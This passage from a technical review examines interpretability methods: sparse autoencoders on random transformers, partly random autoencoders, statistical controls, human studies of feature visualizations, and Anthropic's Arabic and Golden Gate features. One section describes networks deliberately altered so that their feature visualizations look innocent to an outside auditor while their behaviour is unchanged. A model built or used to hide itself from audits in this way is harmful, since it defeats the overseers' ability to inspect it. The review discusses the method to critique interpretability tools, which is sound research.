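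A more charitable reading of those 62% is that the neuron may detect songs, but the novels contain few of them, so the list from the novels consists of leftovers with weak activations. In that case, the diverse corpus would give the right label. If the activation ranges from the two corpora overlap, however, the examples from the novels can't be dismissed this way, because the neuron responds to songs and to something unrelated with comparable strength. Comparing activation values distinguishes these cases, but only if the corpora are kept separate. This seems to me a good reason to follow the paper's recommendation to test a label on several datasets.

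### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Random directions leave the learned network in place. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the network itself. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight matrix, with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix;
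- the same, except that the model keeps its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input;
- the model as it stood before its first training step;
- a control with trained weights, in which each token's input vector is fresh noise every time the token occurs.

A language model described 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored on how well they predicted where the features fired. The three random models scored much closer to the trained model than to the noise-input control. Results on reconstruction measures were broadly similar.

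The control has all the trained weights but no consistent vector for each token, which suggests an explanation. In the random models, every occurrence of "bridge" still starts from the same vector, and the random layers don't scramble it completely. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "bridge" even when the network has learned nothing about bridges.

Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how a feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share that falls on token t in the feature's top examples, the entropy is

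H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in the random models it tended to stay low. The random models' features mostly detected one word or a few words. Such features are easy to describe and produce tidy lists of top examples, so an average score doesn't distinguish a dictionary of word detectors from one of abstract concepts.

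Part of the tidiness may come from the data. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse mixture, x = Dz, where z lists which of many features are present and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

If an input combines feature directions with sparse coefficients z, a random linear layer changes the directions but keeps z, so an autoencoder has as much sparse structure to find after the layer as before it. Heap and colleagues also passed structureless Gaussian inputs through a small random network with a ReLU, and the outputs were easier to reconstruct from a few features than the inputs. Random networks may therefore preserve sparse structure, create it, or both, and Heap and colleagues leave open which matters more in transformers.

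The first version of the paper, titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, suggested that autoencoders offer limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. A later version, with a new title, makes the narrower claim that aggregate scores for trained and random models can be surprisingly similar "under certain conditions". It explicitly does not claim that autoencoders capture nothing extra from trained models. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the entropy measure did separate trained models from random ones. The paper also cites earlier comparisons, on chess models and one-layer transformers, in which trained and random models gave different results.

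### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized the autoencoder. The study has three baselines, which restrict either the encoder vectors wᵢ (the detectors) or the decoder vectors dᵢ (the features' directions):

- In the frozen decoder, each dᵢ is a random vector that never changes, and training adjusts the encoder.
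- In the frozen encoder, each wᵢ is a random vector that never changes, and training adjusts the decoder and the threshold above which the feature fires.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each dᵢ starts as a random vector and may turn during training, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. This allows a turn of up to 37°.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. According to the abstract, the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. Interpretability is an automated score for descriptions of 200 random features, and the body of the paper gives 0.88 on this measure for the soft-frozen decoder. Probing picks the single feature that best tracks a concept, such as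 positive sentiment, and measures how accurately it classifies new texts. Editing tests whether swapping some of the features of "Paris" for those of "Tokyo" makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about the city, such as its language.

These headline figures don't all belong to the same baseline. The results for one common type of autoencoder, averaged over three training runs, show the difference:

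| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The 0.69 on probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 on editing from the soft-frozen one, and no baseline matches the trained autoencoder throughout. The gaps also look larger after allowing for chance. Guessing scores 0.5 on probing, so the frozen encoder keeps about 60% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing. On editing, the frozen decoder scores 0.55, not far above the score of around 0.5 that a method would get by changing nothing, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay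 the same.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the differences statistically across three settings (two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B). The trained autoencoder was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three runs per condition, such tests miss many real differences, so the claim that a largely random autoencoder matches a trained one is too strong. It is more defensible to say that it gets surprisingly close.

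A top-activating list depends on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, and two of the three baselines have a trained encoder. Their good interpretability scores show that a feature can have tidy examples even though the direction it writes into the reconstruction is mostly arbitrary. This is a serious reason not to infer from tidy examples that dᵢ is a direction the model itself uses. But these two baselines don't show that random firing produces tidy examples. The frozen-encoder baseline comes closest to testing that, and it did much worse, with about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7. In a large dictionary, 30% is still more than enough features to fill a paper with good examples. The best-scoring baseline features included ones for measurements and quantities, for future events and deadlines, and for words expressing kindness.

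The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any given concept's direction falling within reach of one of the 73,728 starting vectors is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a decoder vector doesn't have to reach a direction exactly to be useful. It can take the form

dᵢ = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is its random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to r. Training can choose u freely, so the vector can have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept. Two random vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 still permits a similarity of 0.31. Under that limit explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, while probing slipped only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. The baseline is a good demonstration that these scores tolerate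 inaccurate directions, and a poor demonstration that they tolerate random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared features visually. They took autoencoders trained on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, and built copies with random weights. For rarely active features of each, they displayed images from several points in the activation range. In two of the four layers, some trained features were clearer than the random ones. In the other two, many trained features were ambiguous, and the researchers say the distinction is not always sharp. They present the images without ratings.

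### A test with known features

Nobody knows which features an autoencoder should find in real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%.

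The two kinds of figure are less contradictory than they look because the recovered features were almost all among the most frequent. Under the distribution the researchers used, the most frequent 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all feature activity, so an autoencoder can reconstruct well by learning those and approximating the rest. A reader who samples activations at random would mostly see features the autoencoder had learned, but someone looking for a rare concept would probably not find it.

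Frequency is only part of the explanation. When every feature was equally common, the fixed-number autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none (one found 3 of the 3,200), yet still explained about 67% of the variance. The fixed-number type had no such advantage on real activations, where its partly random versions again came close to the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of each other, unlike those of a language model. The test shows that good reconstruction can coexist with the wrong features, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to real dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

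### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found voxels (small cubes of the scan) that apparently responded. They had run so many tests, without correcting for the number, that some were bound to come out positive. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a harder version of this problem. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the salmon's responses, but an effect in a neural network can be far above chance and still be no larger than the effect in a random network.

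The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as an estimate from limited data and test it against random networks. A researcher computes some measure of success T for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none of them does as well as the trained one.

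The paper tries this on probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes for positive and negative film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only in the middle layers. A third experiment tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. Its embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

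The main reply to all these controls is that text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves much of it. The paper accepts this for parts of speech. The layers that failed the test do contain part-of-speech information, but most of it was already in the embeddings, and the test measures how much the trained layers add. Similarly, "fires on the word *bridge*" may be an accurate label for a feature of an untrained transformer, with high specificity and high sensitivity, but that feature isn't evidence of something the network learned. Random-network controls therefore challenge the inference from a clean display to learned computation, but mostly not claims about when a feature fires.

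Which random network to use depends on the question. Randomizing all the weights tests whether training matters at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the later layers tests what those layers contribute, and a partly trained model can show when in training a feature appeared. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report this choice, but exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses. That exemption covers many displays of top-activating examples, but not when they are cited as findings.

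A random control can't show which of several labels is correct. The paper describes an explanation as the best answer, from some permitted set, to questions drawn from some distribution. For a top-activating list, the permitted answers are short phrases, and the corpus determines the questions. On this view, neuron 221 had three labels because each corpus supplied different questions. When two labels answer every question equally well, as "pet" and "animal" do for a list that shows only dogs and cats, the paper recommends reporting both. A picture of an animal that isn't usually a pet, such as a flamingo, would help to choose between them, but more random networks would not.

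## Tests of feature visualizations on people and on altered networks

If a display explains a unit, someone who has studied it should be able to predict how the unit responds to new inputs. Researchers can test this without knowing the correct label for the unit, because they can run the new inputs through the network and check the predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

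utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

The second term matters because people can sometimes guess well without any explanation.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether pictures help people predict the activations of units inside an image network. Earlier experiments had asked people to predict only a network's final decision. In the standard version of the task, a participant sees 18 reference images for one channel of Inception V1, nine that activate it very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs, the query images, and has to pick the one that activates the channel strongly rather than weakly. This is a forced choice between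 the two, so someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

The reference images were either photographs or feature visualizations made with the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, and the query images were always photographs. All the photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures.

In the first experiment, ten people with experience of image networks judged 45 channels. They chose correctly 92 ± 2% of the time with photographs and 82 ± 4% with visualizations (the margins are two standard errors). Without reference images, their accuracy was close to 50%, so the utility was about 42 percentage points for photographs and 32 for visualizations. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more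 than the visualizations.

A second experiment, with 23 participants and 80 channels, varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Accuracy with visualizations | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, first experiment | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strongest and nine weakest, second experiment | 72% | 91% |
| Only one strong image, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

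Many papers present a unit with a single picture, and the last row is closest to this practice. With one visualization, accuracy was only 14 points above chance.

The experiments in the first two rows used the same kind of display, but accuracy with visualizations was ten points lower in the second. The margins of error reflect differences among participants but not the uncertainty from testing only a sample of channels. The 82% figure is therefore less certain than "± 4" suggests, although photographs did better in every comparison.

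The photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the query images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to understand how networks handle real pictures, and that visualizations are supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. That reply works for choosing which kind of picture to print, but it doesn't show that visualizations contain less information, since people may find it easier to compare two photographs than a photograph and a visualization.

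### Experts and hand-picked units

Ten of the 23 participants in the second experiment were experts, and they did not do significantly better than the 13 lay people (p = 0.44). This suggests that the task depends mostly on ordinary visual matching. Participants' ratings of how well the visualizations explained a set of photographs varied greatly and averaged near neutral, so people could do the task without finding the visualizations intuitive. When Borowski and colleagues inspected the channels, they were "often surprised that participants identified the correct image". A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone could say what the channel responds to.

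The first experiment also compared nine channels hand-picked for interpretability, mostly from examples in Olah and colleagues' article, with 36 chosen at random. Accuracy was slightly higher for the hand-picked channels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18 with visualizations and 0.59 with photographs). Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking was a minor issue.

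Nine channels are too few to support such a confident conclusion. All nine came from just one of the four parallel branches in the network's layers, and accuracy with photographs was so high that hand-picking could hardly have improved it. The result also applies only to Inception V1, which researchers often regard as unusually interpretable. The result is some evidence that Olah and colleagues' choices weren't wildly unrepresentative, but it can't show that selection is harmless in general.

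### Predicting what happens when part of a photograph is covered

Olah and colleagues' main argument for optimized images was that they isolate what causes a unit to fire. A dog's eyes usually appear with the rest of its face, for example, so photographs may not show which of them matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of an intervention.

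The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. If the unit responds to eyes, for example, a participant who knows this should pick the copy with the eyes visible.

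Each participant answered 18 of these questions with one of five kinds of help:

- nine feature visualizations;
- nine photographs that strongly activated the unit;
- a mixture of five photographs and four visualizations;
- nine photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most;
- no reference images.

Each group had 50 online participants. Those without reference images were right 60 ± 3% of the time, above chance. Those given visualizations were right 67 ± 4% of the time, and those given other kinds of help 66–67%. By the survey's definition, visualizations had a utility of 7 points, compared with 32 in the first photograph-choosing experiment.

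Simple rules that use no information about the unit did almost as well as people who had seen the visualizations. Choosing the copy that left the main object uncovered scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose patch hid the less varied pixels. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores, because two of the researchers took the test themselves and scored only 1–6 points higher than the online participants.

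This is good evidence against a large causal advantage for visualizations. It is weaker evidence that they contain no causal information, because the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect it. Even the blurred photographs, which directly marked the important patch, helped no more than ordinary photographs. The covering patches all had the same size and shape, so they could not isolate a small detail. In some trials the two copies also produced similar activations, and accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger.

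Accuracy varied a lot between units. For one unit, participants scored clearly below chance, so the reference images may have misled them. Participants also often disagreed with each other. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Average kappa was at most about 0.4, and agreement was relatively low among people who had seen visualizations. They seem to have drawn different conclusions about a unit from the same picture.

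### Larger models and less extreme images

Both experiments used one network from 2014. Larger networks could plausibly be easier to interpret, since they have room to give more concepts their own unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the two-photograph task on 767 randomly selected units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 online participants.

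Larger networks weren't easier to interpret. With photographs as reference images, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network. No network did better than Inception V1, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs also helped people more than visualizations did for every network tested with both. A network trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier) produced some of the most helpful visualizations, but photographs were still far more helpful for that network.

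The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters and the training sets from about 1 million to 400 million images. Growth over these ranges did not noticeably improve interpretability. Much larger vision models already existed in 2023, so the experiment can't rule out an improvement at larger scales.

A more important result came from changing the query images. In the standard task, the strong query image is one of the most strongly activating photographs in the dataset. Borowski and colleagues chose such images to measure how well people could do under the best conditions. But extreme images make the task easy, so a participant can score well while knowing very little about the unit.

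The standard task doesn't test whether a unit has a single meaning, or whether its label holds over most of its activations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes a neuron that responds to snow at the top of its range and to dogs lower down. The strong reference images and the strong query image would all show snow, so a participant could get every question right without knowing about the dogs. Participants could also do well on a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, because the reference images would include both and they would only have to match the query image to one of them.

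Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment for two networks with the same reference images but less extreme query images, taken from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of a unit's activations. With photographs as reference images, accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with visualizations it fell nearly to chance. An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do, so the reference images were of little help even for query images near the top of the unit's range. Accuracy in the easy version also did not predict which units would keep high accuracy in the harder versions, because units with high scores in the easy version often lost a lot of accuracy.

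The harder task might be unfair if the strongest images form a separate group with its own behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no separate group at the top. This is only partly reassuring, because the content of the images can change gradually even when the distribution is smooth. But if the content does change, the harder task has revealed a real problem with relying on the strongest images.

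### Replacing the participants with image similarity

Experiments on people are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of the roughly 7,000 units in Inception V1 would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task. They used DreamSim, a model that predicts how similar two images look to people, to compare each query image q with the reference images:

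m(q) = (average similarity to the strong references) − (average similarity to the weak references)

The query image with the higher m is the better match for the strong references. To get a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, they computed

p = σ(α [m(q⁺) − m(q⁻)])

where q⁺ is the strong query image, q⁻ is the weak one, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α is a constant that sets how confident the score should be. The average of p over 20 pairs of query images is the unit's Machine Interpretability Score. The researchers chose α using 5% of the units that people had already judged, and adjusted nothing else to fit the human results.

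The new score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units. Even a perfect score would reach only about 0.82, because each unit's human accuracy is a noisy estimate from about 30 people. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) had given reason to doubt that this would work, because it compared automatic metrics for explanations with experiments on people and found that the metrics did not represent what mattered to people.

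Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to predict how accurately people would do the task on units that had not yet been tested. From each of two networks, they selected the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest. The average score was 0.99 for the high-scoring units, and 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other for the low-scoring units. When 236 new participants did the task, their accuracy was close to these predictions.

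This is a strong reason to doubt that hand-picking is a minor issue. Forty-two units are only about 0.6% of Inception V1, but they are more than enough to fill a paper's figures, and people can match them almost perfectly. Selecting units by a good measure of clarity can make a large difference, even if Olah and colleagues' choices made little difference in the earlier experiment.

The success of the automated score also suggests that the human experiments may mostly measure whether a unit's extreme images look alike. DreamSim has no information about the unit and only compares pictures, but this is enough to predict nearly all of the predictable variation in human accuracy. People might still form a concept of the unit while doing the task, but they don't have to.

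Results from training a network fit this interpretation. The score was above chance before training, when the units appeared from their images to depend heavily on colour. It rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training data, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that networks first learn simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replace them with more complex ones that are harder for people to understand.

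The automated score let the researchers compare 835 networks and more than 70 million units. They estimate that doing this with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores (a correlation of about −0.5), and Inception V1 had the highest average score. Wider layers tended to score higher, as expected if having more units reduces superposition. A small exploratory comparison found no systematic improvement from sparse autoencoders.

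Better networks may score lower without being harder to understand. A unit that detects a complex concept could score lower than a colour detector because its images look less alike, even if the concept is perfectly clear. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), a study of large vision models, attributes the differences between networks mainly to a minority of very uninterpretable units, which it links to superposition. If this is right, the typical unit's score has changed less than the average.

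It would help to have a separate measure for each way a display can fail. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes one measure for how clear the common theme of a unit's examples is and another for whether they contain several distinct meanings, and compares such measures with human perception in user studies. Another limitation is that all of these experiments ask people to predict activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also defines a "debugging utility", the increase in the chance that someone fixes a model's error after seeing an explanation. An explanation that helps people match photographs won't necessarily increase that chance.

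### Altered networks

People can also misread a unit because its visualization shows the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues call a visualization method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. They did this by altering trained networks.

Optimized images are easy to distinguish from photographs, both in how they look and in how strongly they activate units. A network can therefore contain extra parts that have no effect on how it processes photographs but determine the result when someone optimizes an image. Geirhos and colleagues altered Inception V1 so that optimizing images for units in its final layer produced the visualizations of unrelated classes, or an arbitrary picture such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another network, they made the visualizations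 of all 512 units in one layer almost the same, with no change in accuracy.

A company that wanted to hide something about its model could give an outside auditor, such as a regulator, an altered version whose visualizations look innocent. The attack requires full access to the model and assumes that the auditor uses a fixed, known visualization method. Geirhos and colleagues accept that this scenario may rarely be plausible. The auditor could also check top-activating photographs, but Geirhos and colleagues cite later work showing that people can manipulate those too.

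The demonstration proves that a unit's visualization can be completely unrelated to its behaviour on photographs. But the network was deliberately altered, so the result doesn't show whether, or how far, visualizations of ordinary networks mislead. Someone had to design the extra parts, and there is no obvious reason why normal training would produce them.

### How ordinary networks process visualizations

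Geirhos and colleagues looked for a milder version of the same problem in an unaltered Inception V1. They used the final layer, where each unit stands for a known class, such as "cat". If the visualization of the cat unit shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should activate roughly the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for pairs of images and rescaled the result:

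score = (S_vis − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

Here S_vis is the average similarity between photographs of a class and the visualization for that class, S_same is the similarity between photographs of the same class, and S_diff is the similarity between photographs of different classes. For a visualization of the cat class, a score of 1 means the network processes it as it would another photograph of a cat, while a score of 0 means it is no more similar to a cat photograph than a photograph of a pizza is.

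The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images.

Some of this difference is harmless. A visualization can show the right object in unusual colours and textures, so we should expect low scores in the earliest layers. Geirhos and colleagues make this point too, but argue that the similarity should appear by the middle layers, where units supposedly respond to parts of objects. That seems right, although a score of 1 is a demanding standard. Photographs of one class often share backgrounds and composition as well as the object, and a visualization might leave out the shared background and composition because they don't matter to the unit.

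This conclusion is compatible with the human experiments, in which people who had seen only visualizations chose the right photograph up to 82% of the time. A visualization may help someone recognize photographs that strongly activate a unit even if the network processes those photographs through different intermediate steps than it uses for the visualization. The visualization would then partly indicate what activates the unit without being a good guide to how the network computes the activation. The comparison is also indirect, because the human experiments used units throughout the network, while Geirhos and colleagues visualized only the final layer.

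Geirhos and colleagues describe this check as a necessary condition for trusting a visualization. Passing it is not sufficient, because two images can produce similar activations without the network using those activations in the same way.

### What the strongest input implies about other inputs

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when a visualization is *guaranteed* to be informative. They treat a unit as a function f from images to activations and assume a perfect visualization method, which finds the images with the highest and lowest possible activations and returns both images along with their activations. They then ask how well someone could use this information to predict f(x) for another image x.

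Suppose a unit's lowest activation is 0 and its highest is 1. Someone who always predicts 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. The first theorem shows that no method of predicting activations from visualizations can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit and any such method, there is another possible unit with the same visualizations for which the method is wrong by at least 0.5 on some image. A second theorem shows that visualizations don't even let someone reliably predict whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Both theorems hold for neural networks in general, and also for networks trained in the usual way to reduce error on a dataset.

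A very simple unit is enough to show the problem. Suppose it looks at only two pixels, x and y, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and computes

f(x, y) = ax + (1 − a)y

for some a between 0 and 1. The activation is highest, at 1, when both pixels are fully bright, and lowest, at 0, when both are dark. This is true for every value of a, so the visualizations are always the same. But when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark, the activation is a, which could be 0.1 or 0.9. The visualizations show that both pixels matter and give no information about how much each one matters.

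A unit's extreme activations determine its response to other images only under very strong assumptions. If an image had only one pixel and the unit's activation were a straight-line function of it, the highest and lowest points would determine everything in between. A known limit on how quickly the activation can change between similar images would also help, because images close to the strongest one would then have to activate the unit strongly too. Nobody knows enough about a typical unit to rely on such guarantees.

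However, the theorems are about the worst case, so they don't show that visualizations usually fail. The first theorem counts a rule as a failure if it is badly wrong on even one image. Much the same argument applies to other kinds of evidence. If a unit could compute any function, its activations on a million photographs would not determine its activation on the next one. People trust such evidence because they expect trained networks to be fairly regular. The above-chance accuracy in the human experiments suggests that this expectation is partly right, but only experiments can settle how regular real units are.

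Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to come up with hypotheses, but not to confirm them. They quote a caution from Olah and colleagues' 2017 article, which otherwise presents the method as very promising: "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". The usual advice is to combine visualizations with dataset examples, which gives a reader the chance to notice when the two disagree. This isn't a complete solution, since in the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw a mixture of both did about as well as people who saw only one kind.

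## Showcase features examined across their whole activation range

To find out whether a feature is as consistent as its top 20 examples suggest, researchers have to examine the rest of its activation range. Anthropic's researchers did this for the features they displayed most prominently. The Arabic script feature keeps its meaning over most of its activations, but the Golden Gate Bridge feature probably doesn't, even though its strongest examples look just as convincing.

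### The Arabic script feature

Nobody can label millions of activations by hand, so Bricken and colleagues picked concepts that a computer can recognize from the characters alone. Arabic script occupies known blocks of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. For any string s, they estimated

score(s) = log [ P(s | Arabic script) / P(s) ]

where P(s | Arabic script) is the probability of the string in text written in that script and P(s) is its probability in the whole dataset. Suppose a letter makes up 2% of Arabic-script text and appears nowhere else. Arabic script is 0.13% of the data, so the letter makes up 0.0026% of everything, and its score is ln(0.02 / 0.000026), or about 6.6. A full stop that is equally common in both gets a score of 0. A positive score is therefore evidence of Arabic script. (The score recognizes a script, not a language, so Farsi and Urdu count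 too.)

By this measure, 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires are in Arabic script. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where its activation is above 5. Even the weakest activations are informative, since 25% is about 190 times the share of Arabic script in the data. Weak activations also can't be very numerous. If all activations fell into two groups, one 25% Arabic script and the other 98%, the first group would have to contain about 23% of them to give 81% overall. This is only a rough guide, because the share actually rises gradually with activation.

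Some of the weak activations may be peculiar to one training run. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model on the same data from a different random start, then trained an autoencoder on that model. The second autoencoder also had an Arabic script feature, whose activations correlated at 0.91 with the first feature's, and the new feature was more specific at activations between 0 and 1. So representing Arabic script doesn't require weak activations as unspecific as the first feature's, though the difference could come from either the language model or the autoencoder.

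The score can also make a feature look less specific than it is. For their DNA feature, Bricken and colleagues used a similar score that treats DNA as random strings of the letters A, T, C and G. It misses DNA sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing bases, but the feature fires on these too, so some activations that the score counts as errors are correct. All ten random examples with an activation above 6 were DNA. The score classified many examples at lower levels as not DNA, but it can't show how many of those were real mistakes.

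### Gaps that other features fill

For sensitivity, Bricken and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the feature's activation and the Arabic score, cut off at zero, over about 40 million tokens. They call the feature "relatively sensitive". If we treat the score as simply on or off, we can get a minimum sensitivity from this figure. For a rare concept and a rarely active feature,

r² ≤ P(active | concept), approximately

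because a feature that is inactive on much of the concept can't correlate strongly with it, however well its activations fit elsewhere. Since 0.74² is about 0.55, the feature must fire on at least about 55% of Arabic-script tokens. The true figure could be much higher, because varying activation strengths and false positives also lower the correlation.

The Arabic tokens that the main feature misses follow a pattern. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", where a second Arabic feature fires instead. The tokenizer also splits some Arabic letters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. A more accurate label would be something like "Arabic script, except for certain prefixes and the first halves of split letters".

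These gaps mean that the feature is only one of several that represent Arabic script in the model, but they don't make it polysemantic. If someone removed it and the model could still write Arabic, that wouldn't show that the label was false. Detecting Arabic would require the other features as well.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

References to a bridge have no special characters, so they can't be scored the way Arabic script was. Templeton and colleagues instead gave the feature's label and a text with the activating part highlighted to Claude 3 Opus, another of Anthropic's models, and asked it for a rating from 0 to 3.

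| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole context, compared with ordinary internet text |
| 1 | The label is vaguely related to the context, or related but not near the highlighted text |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the context near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The model rated roughly 1,000 activations from the autoencoder's training data for each of four features, this one and three others. The researchers checked some of the ratings by hand, then plotted how common each rating was at each activation level.

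The strongest activations are essentially all references to the bridge. As activation weakens, the feature becomes less specific and also responds to similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives a rough estimate, made by eye from the published graph, that the label fits less than 10% of the feature's activations and that the model rated the median activation irrelevant to the bridge. It adds that the split could be closer to 99 to 1 than 90 to 10. If the estimate is even approximately right, most of the bridge feature's activations are off-label, compared with at most a fifth of the Arabic feature's.

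Templeton and colleagues give several possible explanations for the weak activations, without choosing between them:

- The strength of an activation may express the model's confidence that the concept is present.
- The feature may fire strongly on central examples and weakly on related ideas, such as other San Francisco landmarks.
- The autoencoder may separate features imperfectly.
- Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular may interfere with each other inside the language model.
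- The label may be slightly wrong, in a way that shows mostly at low activations.

The second explanation is the most reassuring, but it can't explain ratings of 0, because a text about Alcatraz is vaguely related to the Golden Gate Bridge and should get a 1. If half or more of the activations get a 0, at least half occur on text unrelated to the bridge, unless the rating model was often wrong. Confidence isn't a good explanation either, because a model reading a text with no connection to San Francisco has little reason to suspect that the bridge is present.

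Interference would be easier to test. If it is the cause, the unrelated texts should strongly activate *other* features whose directions overlap with the bridge feature's. If they don't, the autoencoder or the label is more likely at fault. Training several autoencoders on the same model would help show which, because a training mistake in one should not reappear in all the others.

Readers also risk explaining weak activations too generously. Templeton and colleagues note that lower activations often keep some connection to the label, giving the example of a transit infrastructure feature that responds weakly to instructions about which holes to pass particular parts through. The feature may really generalize from tunnels to anything that goes through something, but a reader who accepts such a distant connection could find one for a great many texts. To tell whether the generalization is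 real, someone would have to write down the broader label first and then test it on new weak activations.

### Does the bridge feature fire whenever the bridge comes up?

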